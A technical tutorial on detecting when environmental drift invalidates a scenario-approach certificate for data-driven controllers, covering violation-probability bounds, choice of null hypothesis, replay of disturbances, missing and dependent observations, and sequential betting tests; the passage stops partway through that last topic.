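# Detecting when environmental drift invalidates a deployed scenario certificate

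## What a scenario certificate promises and when drift breaks it

The scenario approach designs controllers, and makes other decisions under uncertainty, directly from data. An engineer collects examples of what the environment can do, such as wind records or load profiles, and computes the best controller that works on all of them. Statistical theory then gives an upper bound, called the scenario certificate, on how often that controller will fail on new examples. The certificate requires no model of the environment and no separate test data, but it does require the controller to run in the same environment that produced the data. Over months of operation, winds change with the season, bearings wear and loads grow heavier, so the operator needs a way to detect from operating data when the bound no longer holds.

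### The scenario program and its bound

A scenario, written δ, is one sampled instance of the uncertainty. In control it is often a whole record, for example the gusts over one complete flight, because separate flights come much closer to being independent of one another than successive gusts do. The engineer takes N scenarios and solves the scenario program:

minimise c(x) over x in X, subject to f(x, δ(i)) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

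The vector x contains the d decision variables, such as the coefficients of a control law, and c(x) is the quantity to minimize, such as energy use. f(x, δ) is positive when controller x breaks its constraint under δ, for instance when a drone strays more than two metres from its path.

The solution respects the constraint in all N scenarios by construction. How it will do on a new scenario is a separate matter, and the violation probability measures it:

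V(x) = P{δ : f(x, δ) > 0}.

Here P is the distribution that generates the scenarios. The theory starts from the premise, as Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), in *The scenario approach*, explain, that P exists but the designer does not know it. So nobody can compute V(x), and the most one can hope for is a bound. For convex programs, in which the cost, the set X and the function f are all convex in x, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved in 2008 that

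Suppose a convex scenario program with d decision variables is solved using N independent samples from a distribution P, and let V(x) be the probability that a new sample from P violates the constraints at the solution x. The scenario certificate bounds the probability that V(x) exceeds ε: Pᴺ{V(x) > ε} ≤ β, with β = Σ (N choose i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, where i runs from 0 to d − 1.

A scenario certificate involves two probabilities. The certified level ε is the maximum share of future draws that will break the constraint in operation. The number β bounds the chance that the N design scenarios were so unrepresentative that the resulting controller exceeds ε. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* compares each design run to the toss of a biased coin that comes up "failure" with probability at most β. Designers usually make β very small; *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) gives 10⁻⁵ and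 10⁻⁶ as typical choices. By the time the controller is in service, V(x) is a fixed number, either below ε or above it, and it changes only if P changes.

The sum for β is a binomial tail, the probability of fewer than d violations in N independent trials that each violate with probability ε. It depends on d because a convex program with d variables has at most d support constraints, which are the scenarios whose removal would change the solution. At most d scenarios therefore determine the controller, however large N is, and the rest act as test cases that it has passed. Campi and Garatti call a problem fully supported if it has exactly d support constraints with probability 1. For such problems the bound holds with equality, so improving it requires additional assumptions.

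### The running example in numbers

For a controller with d = 20 decision variables, N = 1,000 scenarios and a certified level of ε = 0.05, the formula gives β ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about 3 in 10 million. This is the probability of 19 or fewer violations in 1,000 trials when the violation probability is 0.05 and the expected number is 50. An operator who later finds strong evidence of a violation probability above 5% can therefore largely rule out bad luck at the design stage as the explanation.

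Older results were far weaker. For the same numbers, the bound that preceded this one, (N choose d)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ, is roughly 5 × 10¹⁹, which is useless because a probability is never more than 1. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) had bounded the mean of V(x) by d/(N + 1), here 20/1,001. By Markov's inequality, the chance that V(x) exceeds 0.05 is then at most 40%.

For fully supported problems, the theorem gives the full distribution of V(x) over repeated design runs, which is Beta(d, N − d + 1). In the example this is Beta(20, 981), with a mean just under 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.0044. V(x) falls between 0.012 and 0.03 in about 95% of design runs. The example therefore uses a violation probability of 0.02 at deployment, which drift later raises to 0.10. In every 1,000 draws, the operator would see about 20 violations before the drift and 100 after it, while the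 certificate's limit is 50. In problems that are not fully supported, V(x) tends to be smaller, because the Beta distribution is then only an upper bound.

To illustrate the result, Campi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they fitted an interval predictor with three parameters to 100 points and computed the true violation probability. It never exceeded 0.11; under the theory, the chance of exceeding that value is 7.73 × 10⁻⁴ per run. When they repeated the exercise with a quite different data distribution, the violation probabilities followed the same Beta distribution.

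Non-convex designs need another route, because d no longer limits the number of support constraints. Campi and colleagues give an example with two variables in which all six scenarios are necessary to reproduce the solution. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, therefore compute the solution first, count the scenarios k that suffice to reproduce it, and only then read off a level ε(k). With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, a count of 6 gives 5.4% and a count of 11 gives 7.7%. A sharper version, which Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, restate, takes the smallest such count (the "complexity" of the solution) and sets ε(k) = 1 − t, where t is the root between 0 and 1 of

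(β/N) · Σ (i choose k) · tⁱ⁻ᵏ = (N choose k) · tᴺ⁻ᵏ, where i runs from k to N − 1.

For N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, a complexity of 20 gives an upper bound on the violation probability of about 5.5%, compared with 11.2% from the earlier formula, and a complexity of 10 gives 3.8%. The result covers general decision rules that meet some consistency conditions, mainly that new scenarios change the decision exactly when the decision fails on one of them. If the set of necessary scenarios is also unique, Wooding and colleagues give a lower bound. For a complexity of 20, the two-sided interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.6%, so a valid certificate leaves the actual violation probability quite uncertain. It makes little difference to a monitor which of these theorems produced ε, because they all assume independent draws from one distribution.

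### Where the proofs need a fixed distribution

To bound the mean violation probability, Calafiore and Campi consider N + 1 scenarios. They leave out each one in turn, design a controller on the other N, and check whether it violates the scenario left out. It can do so only if leaving that scenario out changed the solution, which is the case for at most d of the N + 1. In the example, at most 20 of 1,001 checks fail, whatever the data look like. The assumption that all N + 1 scenarios are independent draws from P enters only after this count. Under that assumption, each scenario has the same chance of being one that fails, so the last one, which represents a new draw in operation, fails with probability at most 20/1,001.

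If the last scenario comes from a different distribution P′, it is still true that at most 20 of the 1,001 checks fail. But the symmetry between scenarios no longer holds, so the last scenario could be among the 20 every time, and the bound on its failure probability becomes 1.

The proof of the binomial tail uses the i.i.d. assumption twice. Campi and Garatti fix the d scenarios that determine the solution and write α for its violation probability. The other N − d scenarios must all satisfy the constraint, which happens with probability (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. Independence justifies multiplying the N − d probabilities, and the single distribution justifies using the same α for past scenarios and future draws. Calafiore and Campi write that P plays a "double role", in sampling the uncertainty and in assessing the result. If P changes to P′, the 980 scenarios that the controller passed are still good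 evidence about α under P, but they carry no information about the violation probability under P′.

In one example, Campi and Garatti draw 1,650 points in the plane and construct the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵, the strip holds at least 99% of the probability mass. Suppose drift then shifts every later point up by more than the strip's vertical width. At least 99% of the new points will now fall outside the strip, and the original 1,650 points cannot be used to detect the shift.

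Scenario bounds are "distribution-free", meaning that they hold for every P, so the designer need not know which P applies. The bounds still require P to stay the same between design and use. In the simulation with two data distributions above, each predictor was tested on new data from the same distribution that had produced its training points. If the experimenters had swapped the distributions between fitting and testing, the theorem would not have applied.

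Campi and colleagues write that the assumption often holds only approximately or for a limited time, and they list varying distributions among the main open problems of the theory. *Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment* (Shukla, Zhang and Xie, 2024) gives the example of power systems, where forecast errors grow with the forecast horizon and so do not share one distribution. The controller can also cause the change. In the grid-security problem of *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), the controller influences the network's operating point, so the conditions it meets generally differ from any historical record.

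One response is to build the change into the bound. Shukla and colleagues let each scenario come from a different distribution and derive sample sizes by assuming that every such distribution lies within a given Wasserstein distance of the one under which the constraint must hold. (The Wasserstein distance measures, roughly, how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other.) Some link of this kind seems unavoidable. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) describes provable guarantees without any connection between P and P′ as extremely challenging. But the designer must choose the distance in advance, and monitoring is for cases where nobody can say beforehand how far the environment will move.

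### How environments drift

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes a drift by its starting point, its end point and the width between them. Sudden drift has width zero. For example, if a drone takes on a payload heavier than any in the design data, the violation probability might jump from 0.02 to 0.10 between one flight and the next. Quick equipment failures and unforeseen weather, both examples from *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), also cause sudden drift.

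Gradual drift can come about because the old and the new environment alternate while the new one takes over. In autumn, calm days and stormy days interleave, and the stormy ones become more frequent. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) models this as a mixture,

Pₜ = P_A + s(t) · (P_B − P_A), where s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and u = 4(t − t₀)/w,

in which the weight s(t) of the new environment climbs from 0 to 1 around time t₀, over a duration w. The violation probability of a fixed controller is the same mixture of its old and new values. In the running example it equals 0.02 + 0.08 · s(t), which passes 0.05 when the new environment accounts for 37.5% of the draws, shortly before the midpoint of the transition. Harmful drift, meaning a change that lifts the violation probability above the certified level, therefore starts a good deal later than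 the drift itself. For a monitor of the certificate the later moment is the one that counts.

Wear is gradual in a different sense. A single environment changes little by little, with no switch to a second one, as when the play in a gearbox grows slightly every week. The literature often calls this incremental drift. The violation probability need not rise in proportion to the wear. A worn gearbox may cause hardly any extra violations until the play has used up the design margin, and many soon afterwards.

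Recurring drift brings back conditions in which the system has already operated, such as winter winds, so a certificate can hold on average over the year but fail in one season. Suppose the certified violation probability is 0.05, and the actual probability is 0.10 in winter and 0.02 in the other three quarters. The yearly average is 0.04, so an engineer who drew scenarios from the whole year could say the certificate still holds. Shukla and colleagues define the violation probability separately for each time step, and by that definition the bound fails every winter. Engineers need to decide which of these two claims to monitor before any data come in.

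Temporary drift ends by itself and may never return. For example, a 200-flight contract to carry heavy loads would produce about 20 violations instead of 4, after which the old conditions would return. A slow monitor can miss the episode or raise its alarm when there is nothing left to correct.

### The room between 0.02 and 0.05

Many changes in the environment leave the certificate true. In the running example, the violation probability can grow to two and a half times its original value before the bound fails. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. A violation is one such event, defined by a fixed set of disturbances, so its probability cannot change by more than the distance between the old and new distributions. A shift of up to 0.03 in total variation distance is therefore always benign here. Much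 larger shifts can also be benign. If the wind drops, or gusts turn to a direction in which the controller has plenty of room, the distribution of disturbances changes greatly but violations become rarer.

Measurements on learned robot policies show this kind of slack, and also show that drift can exceed it. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) reports a bound of 0.05 from a calibration method that is not the scenario approach but depends on the calibration data in the same way. The median violation rate was 0.027 under the original conditions and rose to between 0.038 and 0.044 under three milder shifts, still within the bound. When a parameter σ left the range used for calibration, the rate exceeded the bound, reaching 0.054 at σ = 0.21, 0.087 at 0.25 and 0.112 at 0.30. The paper's remedy is to calibrate on a somewhat wider range than one expects to meet, which in effect adds slack.

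The operator cannot count on this slack, though, because the certificate does not specify its size. It guarantees V(x) ≤ 0.05 at deployment. The value 0.02 is an expectation for this type of design, and a particular controller might have started at 0.03. The slack mainly affects what a monitor should look for, because a detector that reacts to any change in the disturbances will often go off while the certificate is still true.

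### False alarms and detection delay

A monitor raises a false alarm when it sounds while the violation probability is still at or below the certified level. A false alarm leads to an inspection and perhaps a shutdown or an unnecessary redesign. Under this definition, an alarm about benign drift is also false, even though the environment has changed. The monitor can also sound too late. Detection delay is the time from the onset of harmful drift to the alarm, during which the system runs under a guarantee that no longer holds.

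Two crude rules show the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. Suppose the operator sees after every draw whether the constraint was violated, and treats the first violation as an alarm. After the violation probability drifts to 0.10, the alarm comes after 10 draws on average, but at the original 0.02 there is a false alarm every 50 draws on average. If the operator instead waits for two violations in a row, the average time to a false alarm at 0.02 rises to 2,550 draws, but the average delay after the drift grows to 110 draws, or about 11 violations. False alarms are more frequent near the boundary. At a violation probability of exactly 0.05, where the certificate is still true, the second rule gives a false alarm after 420 draws on average.

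Small drifts take much longer to detect. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which certifies machine-learning systems that may decline to answer, reports that its monitoring caught a 2.5% shift in the relation between inputs and outcomes within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. A drift that raises the violation probability from 0.02 to 0.10 is comparatively easy to detect. A rise to only 0.06 would also invalidate the certificate, but an operator would have to distinguish 6 violations per 100 draws from the 5 that the certificate allows.

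## Choosing the claim to test and the data to record

A monitor is a statistical test that runs during operation. It starts from a claim, the null hypothesis, and rejects it once the data would be very unlikely if the claim were true. The designer fixes in advance α, the largest acceptable probability of rejecting a true claim. Failure to reject the claim proves little, because there may be too few data, so the choice of null hypothesis determines which conclusion requires evidence. An operator with a scenario certificate can choose among three null hypotheses.

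| Claim under test | If the test rejects it | As long as it does not |
|---|---|---|
| No change: the disturbances still follow the design distribution P | The environment has changed, perhaps harmlessly | No change has shown up yet |
| Within the bound: the violation probability is at most ε | The certificate no longer holds | The certificate may or may not hold |
| Above the bound: the violation probability exceeds ε | There is positive evidence of safety, and operation continues | Safety is unproven, and the operator stops or uses a fallback |

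### The burden of proof

Many drift detectors test the no-change claim. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that this suits deployed systems badly because harmless changes also set off the alarm. In one of their examples, a classifier separates two well-separated groups, and one group shrinks from 70% of the data to 30%. The distribution changes a great deal, but the classifier still works. Harm is also hard to judge by eye. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested for a 10% rise in its error rate under several distortions. Only moving the digits slightly, arguably the mildest distortion to a human viewer, did consistent harm. Still, a test of the no-change claim can react to unusual disturbances before they break a constraint, which is useful when violations are very rare.

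The within-bound claim is that Vₜ ≤ ε for every t, where Vₜ is the deployed controller's violation probability at time t. This extends the certificate over time, so an alarm is evidence against the certificate. However large the drift, the false-alarm probability stays at or below α as long as Vₜ never exceeds ε.

For a certificate about the next flight, the monitor should test the claim "for every t", meaning it should test whether the risk exceeds its limit at any single time. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) do this in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*. When Podkopaev and Ramdas let the distribution drift, they test the average risk since monitoring began, which is appropriate only if the operator promised an average. The average can be slow to reflect a rise in risk. If the violation probability is 0.02 for 1,000 flights and 0.10 from then on, the average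 reaches 0.05 only after another 600 flights, with about 60 violations among them.

The absence of an alarm when testing the within-bound claim does not prove safety. If drift has raised the violation probability to 0.10, there is a 12% chance that the next 20 flights will pass without a violation. A monitor may also raise no alarm because its data feed has failed. Timans and colleagues bound the probability of an alarm while the risk stays within its limit, but they note that this guarantee does not apply when the risk exceeds the limit. They also prove that an alarm will eventually occur if the risk stays above the limit, but that result does not bound how long it will take.

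To test the above-bound claim, the operator presumes that the violation probability is above 0.05 and flies normally only after the data have rejected this. With α = 0.05 and a sample size fixed in advance, 59 flights without a violation are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049. But a controller with a violation probability of 0.02 completes 59 flights without a violation only 30% of the time. A more practical rule is to allow at most nine violations in 320 flights. A controller at exactly 0.05 passes this test about 4% of the time, and one at 0.02 passes about 89% of the time.

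Timans and colleagues note that the reversed test gives lasting assurance only if the distribution is static. If it drifts, 320 good flights are evidence only about those flights. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* addresses this by collecting new evidence in every control window. Its method decides which possible line outages in a power grid an operator may skip when checking for overloads. It runs the full calculation on a random sample of outages and allows skipping only where an upper confidence limit on the violation rate is within the budget. Otherwise, the operator has to check every outage.

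A reasonable null hypothesis depends on what the operator already knows. At deployment, the certificate is evidence of safety with confidence 1 − β, so it makes sense for the operator to presume that the bound holds and look for evidence against it. After an alarm or a planned change, such as a heavier payload, that evidence no longer applies, so the operator should presume that the bound fails until new data show otherwise.

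### Alarms without drift

An alarm against the within-bound claim can come from chance, from an unlucky design sample or from harmful drift. To bound the first two together, suppose that the environment has not changed at all. The deployed controller x either meets the certified level or does not, so

P(alarm) = P(alarm and V(x) ≤ ε) + P(alarm and V(x) > ε) ≤ α + β.

The first term covers controllers for which the within-bound claim is true, and for each of these the test raises an alarm with probability at most α. The certificate limits the second term to β, even if the test always raises an alarm in that case. The bound also holds under benign drift, because a controller that started within the certified level stays within it.

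The derivation requires monitoring data independent of the design sample. The 1,000 design scenarios would show no violations, whatever the value of V(x). If the design scenarios came from a simulator, an alarm may reveal a mismatch between the simulator and the real environment that existed from the first flight.

In the running example, with α = 0.01, the probability of an alarm without harmful drift is at most 0.0100003, so the risk of an unlucky design sample adds almost nothing to the bound. If the designer had accepted β = 0.01, an unlucky design sample would have deserved as much attention as unlucky monitoring data. One way to check for an unlucky design sample is to replay archived records from the design period that the designer did not use. If the controller fails too often on those records, it was never within the certified level.

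Podkopaev and Ramdas prove a bound of the same form for systems without a certificate. They use held-out data to estimate the original error rate and compute an upper limit on it, which is too low with probability at most δ_S. They then compare this limit with a lower limit on the current error rate. The probability that the lower limit is ever too high is at most δ_T. The false-alarm probability is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T, and they usually set δ_S = δ_T. With 1,000 held-out points, their upper limit was about 0.025 above the estimate. A scenario certificate replaces the first step and needs no held-out data. Because the certified level depends only logarithmically on 1/β, the designer can make β tiny and leave almost all of the allowed false-alarm probability to the monitor.

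The probability that a given alarm is false depends on how often harmful drift occurs, so it is not simply α + β. Suppose α = 0.01 and the monitor always catches harmful drift. If harmful drift occurs in 1% of deployments, 1% of deployments produce a correct alarm and up to 0.99% produce a false one, so as few as about half of alarms are correct. If harmful drift occurs in 20% of deployments, at least 96% of alarms are correct.

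### Certificates with an allowance for shift

Some certificates already allow for a limited change in the environment. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, derive one for the case where the Wasserstein distance between the design distribution P and the deployment distribution P′ is at most a known number μ. They surround each scenario with a ball that contains every disturbance within a distance R. Then they count the scenarios whose ball contains a violation, together with those that lie exactly on the edge of the constraint. From this count, scenario theory gives an upper bound ε_R on the probability that the ball around a new draw from P contains a violation. With confidence 1 − β, the violation probability under P′ is then at most

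ε_R + μ/R.

The proof pairs draws from P with draws from P′ so that the average distance within a pair is μ, or as close to μ as one likes. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction μ/R of the pairs are more than R apart. In every other pair, if the new draw is a violation, then the ball of radius R around the old draw contains a violation, which has probability at most ε_R.

A larger R shrinks the second term but usually raises the first, so the designer tries several values. In one example, Campi and colleagues drew 500 points from a disc of radius 1 and took the smallest convex set containing them. For μ = 0.001, the best of 30 values of R gave a bound of 0.2088 on the probability that a new point falls outside the set. Two shifts they constructed to be harmful produced actual probabilities of 0.0719 and 0.1178. Trying 30 values of R raises the probability of a wrong bound from β to at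 most 30β.

An allowance for drift changes the claim the monitor should test. If a certificate guarantees at most 0.08 for every environment within distance μ, the null hypothesis is V ≤ 0.08. A drift to 0.06 then no longer contradicts the certificate. A drift to 0.10 still does, but it is much harder to detect. At 0.10, the relative entropy per flight is 0.0207 against a limit of 0.05 but only 0.0025 against a limit of 0.08, so an alarm takes about eight times as many flights. An operator who cannot tolerate more than 5% therefore needs a design for which ε_R + μ/R is at most 0.05.

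An alarm is now evidence that the environment has moved further than the designer assumed, because the probability of an alarm is at most α + β while the environment stays within distance μ. This holds even if the environment drifts toward conditions the controller handles poorly, since the bound of Campi and colleagues covers all distributions within that distance at once. The absence of an alarm does not show that the distance is still below μ, because the environment can move further than that without doing harm.

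The allowance can be worth including. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* applies the same bound to a car park that sells the storage capacity of parked electric vehicles. On average over 40 shifted test distributions, the robust schedule stayed below its certified level, whereas an ordinary schedule designed from 2,000 scenarios exceeded that level. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) gives a bound for whole trajectories with the same kind of extra term.

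### Replaying disturbances through the constraint

The certificate bounds the probability of the event f(x, δ) > 0, and the engineer already has the function f from the design. After each flight, the operator can use the measured gusts δₜ to compute the violation indicator for the deployed controller: Iₜ = 1 if f(x, δₜ) > 0, and Iₜ = 0 otherwise. The car-park study estimated violation probabilities in this way, by running 10,000 simulated records of departures and battery capacity through a fixed schedule. Physical failures are worse monitoring data because they are costly and may not coincide with the event that the certificate covers.

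In some applications, replay is the only option. Grid operators want to know whether losing any one line would overload another. Almost none of these losses ever happen, so operators have to compute the outcome of each one.

The monitor should replay the certified constraint itself, not a faster substitute. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* tests one such substitute, a fast linear score used to decide which outages looked safe enough to skip the full calculation, with a threshold calibrated on historical data. On two of three test networks, 50% to 86% of the skipped outages caused overloads, against a limit of 15%. In the largest network under stress, 97% of the outages that caused overloads had scores that predicted none, so no choice of threshold could have helped. Where the full calculation is too slow to run every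 time, the operator can run it on a random sample, chosen without regard to scores or outcomes. The paper's method, which uses such samples, stayed within the limit on all three networks and avoided 29% to 75% of the full calculations. In a drone monitor, replaying only one flight in five would delay detection, which would take about five times as many flights.

Replay also will not reveal a weakening motor if δ covers only the wind, because the function f contains a model of the drone. The operator should therefore log the physical outcome next to the replayed one. If a flight strays in reality but not in the replay, that suggests a fault in the model or the measurements, and the certificate is in doubt even if the wind has not changed. Storing the value of f, and not only its sign, is also useful because the value indicates how close each flight came to a violation.

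### Matching the unit of observation

In the drone example one scenario is one flight, so a flight that breaks the constraint counts as one violation, however long it spends outside the permitted corridor. Suppose each violating flight spends 12 of its 600 seconds outside. After the violation probability drifts to 0.10, only 0.2% of all flight seconds are in violation. An operator who compared this figure with the certified 5% would see no reason for concern.

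The opposite mistake, comparing a per-step bound with the fraction of episodes that contain a violation, causes false alarms. For example, a certificate may bound the violation probability of each time step by 5% when the actual probability is 2%. The certificate is then true, but if the steps are independent, about 33% of 20-step episodes contain at least one violation.

Step-level bounds are common in model predictive control, where the controller computes a new plan at every step. *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2013) bounds the expected probability that the next state leaves the permitted set, given the current state. Such a controller draws fresh scenarios for each plan, and the expectation already averages over that draw. If fresh disturbances are independent of the past and the bound is ε at every state, the next state leaves the permitted set with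 probability at most ε, given everything that has happened so far. The probability of a false alarm is then at most α, and β does not need to be added.

Sometimes the unit is less obvious. Campi and colleagues used data from 16 flights of a remotely piloted model airliner to build intervals for its lift. They picked 1,350 of the 36,006 data points from the first 12 flights at random, and the theory bounded the share of wrong predictions by 3.17%. The share was 1.36% on other points from the same 12 flights and 1.92% on the four remaining flights. Random selection made the points nearly independent draws from the first 12 flights. A new flight is a draw from a larger population, to which the ordinary certificate does not apply, so the bound was not guaranteed for the last four flights even though it held there.

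### Missing, late and suppressed outcomes

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that a check on a partly observed run, such as a flight in progress, can be inconclusive. A drone that has left its corridor has violated the constraint, but one that is still inside might leave it later. If the operator logs violations at once and clean flights only a week later, the first week's log will contain only violations. The operator can avoid this by deciding the order of evaluation in advance, for example by planned landing time, and entering both kinds of outcome on the same schedule. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for outcomes that arrive late and in batches, but the waiting time then adds to the detection delay.

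The cautious way to count missing records depends on the null hypothesis. When testing the within-bound claim, counting a missing outcome as "no violation" keeps the false-alarm probability at α. When testing the above-bound claim, only counting it as a violation preserves the guarantee. Both choices can distort the apparent violation probability. If 3% of records go missing and count as violations, a controller with a true violation probability of 0.02 appears to have one of 0.049, almost the certified level. If half of the violating flights lose their records, say because storms disrupt the radio link, and the operator counts them as clean, a true probability of 0.10 looks like 0.05.

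A fallback controller, which takes over when a violation seems imminent, removes from the data many of the violations that would reveal drift. Suppose it steps in on 80% of the flights that would otherwise violate the constraint, and on no others. After drift raises the violation probability without the fallback to 0.10, the certified controller completes 92% of flights on its own and violates the constraint on 2% of all flights. The violation rate among the flights it completes is 2.2%, so an operator who looks only at those flights would conclude that nothing had changed since deployment.

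The same problem arises in medicine, where Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, study algorithms that predict complications. Doctors treat the patients with high predicted risk, which prevents the complications, and the untreated patients are mostly those at low risk. Monitoring only the untreated patients can cause false alarms or long delays. Feng and colleagues show that this monitoring remains valid if it tracks the outcome for a given predicted risk and one of two conditions holds. Either the treatment decision, given the prediction, is independent of the outcome the patient would have without treatment, or the bias from selective treatment stays constant over time.

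The usual statistical correction gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. Feng and colleagues object that the weights are hard to estimate while doctors' trust in the algorithm is changing, and that false alarms increase when some patients almost always receive treatment. A fallback controller can be an extreme case of the second problem. If it always takes over above some predicted risk, the certified controller has no comparable flights to weight more heavily.

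Replay avoids the problem as long as the disturbances do not depend on which controller is flying. The operator can run the recorded gusts through the certified controller and check whether it would have strayed. This works for wind but not for road traffic, where other drivers react to the vehicle. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues more generally that a system that affects its own outcomes needs a causal monitoring target, and that the choice of target limits which data can be used. For a certificate, the target is the violation probability of the certified controller on its own, unless the designer included the fallback in f, in which case the operator should count the outcomes with the fallback.

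### Dependence between observations

Modern sequential tests do not require independent flights. Timans and colleagues, for instance, test the claim

P(Iₜ = 1 | past) ≤ ε for every t.

This removes an assumption about the data but makes the null hypothesis stricter than the certificate. V(x) is an average over all weather that P can produce, whereas the conditional probability has to stay below ε even during a storm.

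Suppose that violations cluster, so that a flight violates with probability 0.5 after a violating flight and 0.0102 after a clean one. The long-run rate is still 0.02, well within the certified level, but the conditional claim is false after every violation. The rule of two violations in a row then gives an alarm every 198 flights on average, compared with every 2,550 when flights are independent. *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM* (2008) finds that the Bernoulli CUSUM, the most efficient chart for independent yes-or-no data, is also not robust to this kind of dependence.

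Whether such an alarm counts as false depends on what the operator promised. Banks face this question when they test forecasts of their largest likely losses. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) explains that the traditional tests are insensitive to clustering because they only count how often losses exceed the forecast. Later tests, it adds, use the conditional probability of exceeding the forecast, because several bad days in a row can quickly exhaust a bank's capital. A drone operator with one spare aircraft might also care about clusters. An operator who promised only a long-run rate needs to reduce the dependence in the data before testing.

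The simplest way to handle dependence within an episode, such as a flight, is to count the whole episode as one observation. The car-park study treats a whole record of departures as one scenario for this reason. It allows any correlation within a record, but argues that departures on a given day have little to do with those on the same weekday in later weeks. With this approach, an operator with one flight a day gets only one observation a day.

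If whole flights are still dependent, the operator can space the observations out. In the clustered example, the probability of a violation k flights after another is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.49ᵏ, which is 0.076 for k = 4 and 0.048 for k = 5. Keeping every fifth flight therefore makes the conditional claim true again. The kept flights are not fully independent, but the overall violation rate of 0.02 is far enough below the certified 0.05 to allow for the remaining dependence. Detection becomes five times slower, however. If the kept flights are close to independent after the drift to 0.10, the rule of two violations in a row takes about 550 flights instead of 110.

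To use every flight, the operator can average the indicators over a block of consecutive flights and treat the average as one observation. The test of Timans and colleagues permits this because it accepts any value between 0 and 1. In the example, a block must contain at least 32 flights, because with fewer, a violation just before the block can still push its expected average above 0.05. With blocks, the operator can raise an alarm only at the end of each block. The operator could instead keep all the data and increase the alarm threshold, but this requires a model of the dependence, and drift may change the dependence too.

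None of these remedies distinguishes a long storm from a temporary harmful drift. If the clusters last for months, the operator has to decide whether they are part of the environment that the certificate covers, and choose the spacing or block length accordingly.

Dependence among the design scenarios is more serious, because it undermines β. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) extends some bounds on the violation probability to dependent scenarios. *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (2014) uses a standard technique from learning theory, which cuts N observations into blocks of length t and treats them as only N/(2t) effective observations, with a further penalty for the dependence that remains between blocks. With t = 10, a record of 1,000 successive gusts counts as 50 observations. For a design with 20 decision variables, even 50 independent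 scenarios would guarantee only that the mean violation probability is at most 20/51, or 39%.

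## Testing the certified bound continuously

An operator who replays every flight gets a stream of violation indicators I₁, I₂, … and wants to reject the within-bound claim soon after it becomes false. In a binomial test after n flights, the operator computes a p-value, the probability of at least as many violations as occurred if the violation probability were exactly ε, and rejects the claim if the p-value is at most α. This keeps the false-alarm probability at or below α if the operator runs the test once, at a sample size chosen in advance. But when a monitor runs the test after every flight and raises an alarm at the first rejection, the false-alarm probability can exceed α.

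### Why repeating a fixed-sample test fails

Suppose α = 0.01 and the violation probability is exactly 0.05, so that the certificate is true and every alarm is false. The binomial test rejects if two of the first three flights violate the constraint, or three of the first nine, or four of the first 17, and so on. Each of these events has a probability below 1%, but any one of them sets off the alarm, so the probability of a false alarm rises from 0.7% by the third flight to 1.4% by the ninth and 3.0% by the 48th.

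When an ordinary test is repeated as data arrive, the chance of a false alarm keeps rising for as long as the monitor runs. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain that someone who stops at the first small p-value will typically end up rejecting a true claim with probability 1, which is called "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated the effect with a variable that equals 1 with probability 0.6. They computed the usual lower confidence limit for that probability, based on the normal distribution, which should be above 0.6 at most 10% of the time. It met that standard when they computed it only once for each simulated sample. When they recomputed it as the data came in, the share of runs in which it had been above 0.6 at some point soon passed 10%.

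A simple repair is to divide α among the tests, for example by running the i-th test at level 6α/(π²i²), so that the levels add up to α. This is valid but more conservative than necessary, because consecutive tests share almost all their data. At flight 223, the level would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and an alarm would require 32 violations. A single binomial test planned for that flight would require 20. The test described next requires 23, and the operator can check it after every flight.

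### Betting against the certificate

The operator keeps a running measure of evidence, M, which starts at M₀ = 1. Each flight multiplies it by a factor:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ · (1 + λₜ(Iₜ − ε)).

M behaves like the wealth of a gambler who bets on violations at odds that would be fair if the violation probability were ε. The number λₜ sets the size of the bet. A violation multiplies the wealth by 1 + λₜ(1 − ε), and a clean flight multiplies it by 1 − λₜε. If the certificate holds, no betting strategy makes money on average, so large gains are evidence against the certificate.

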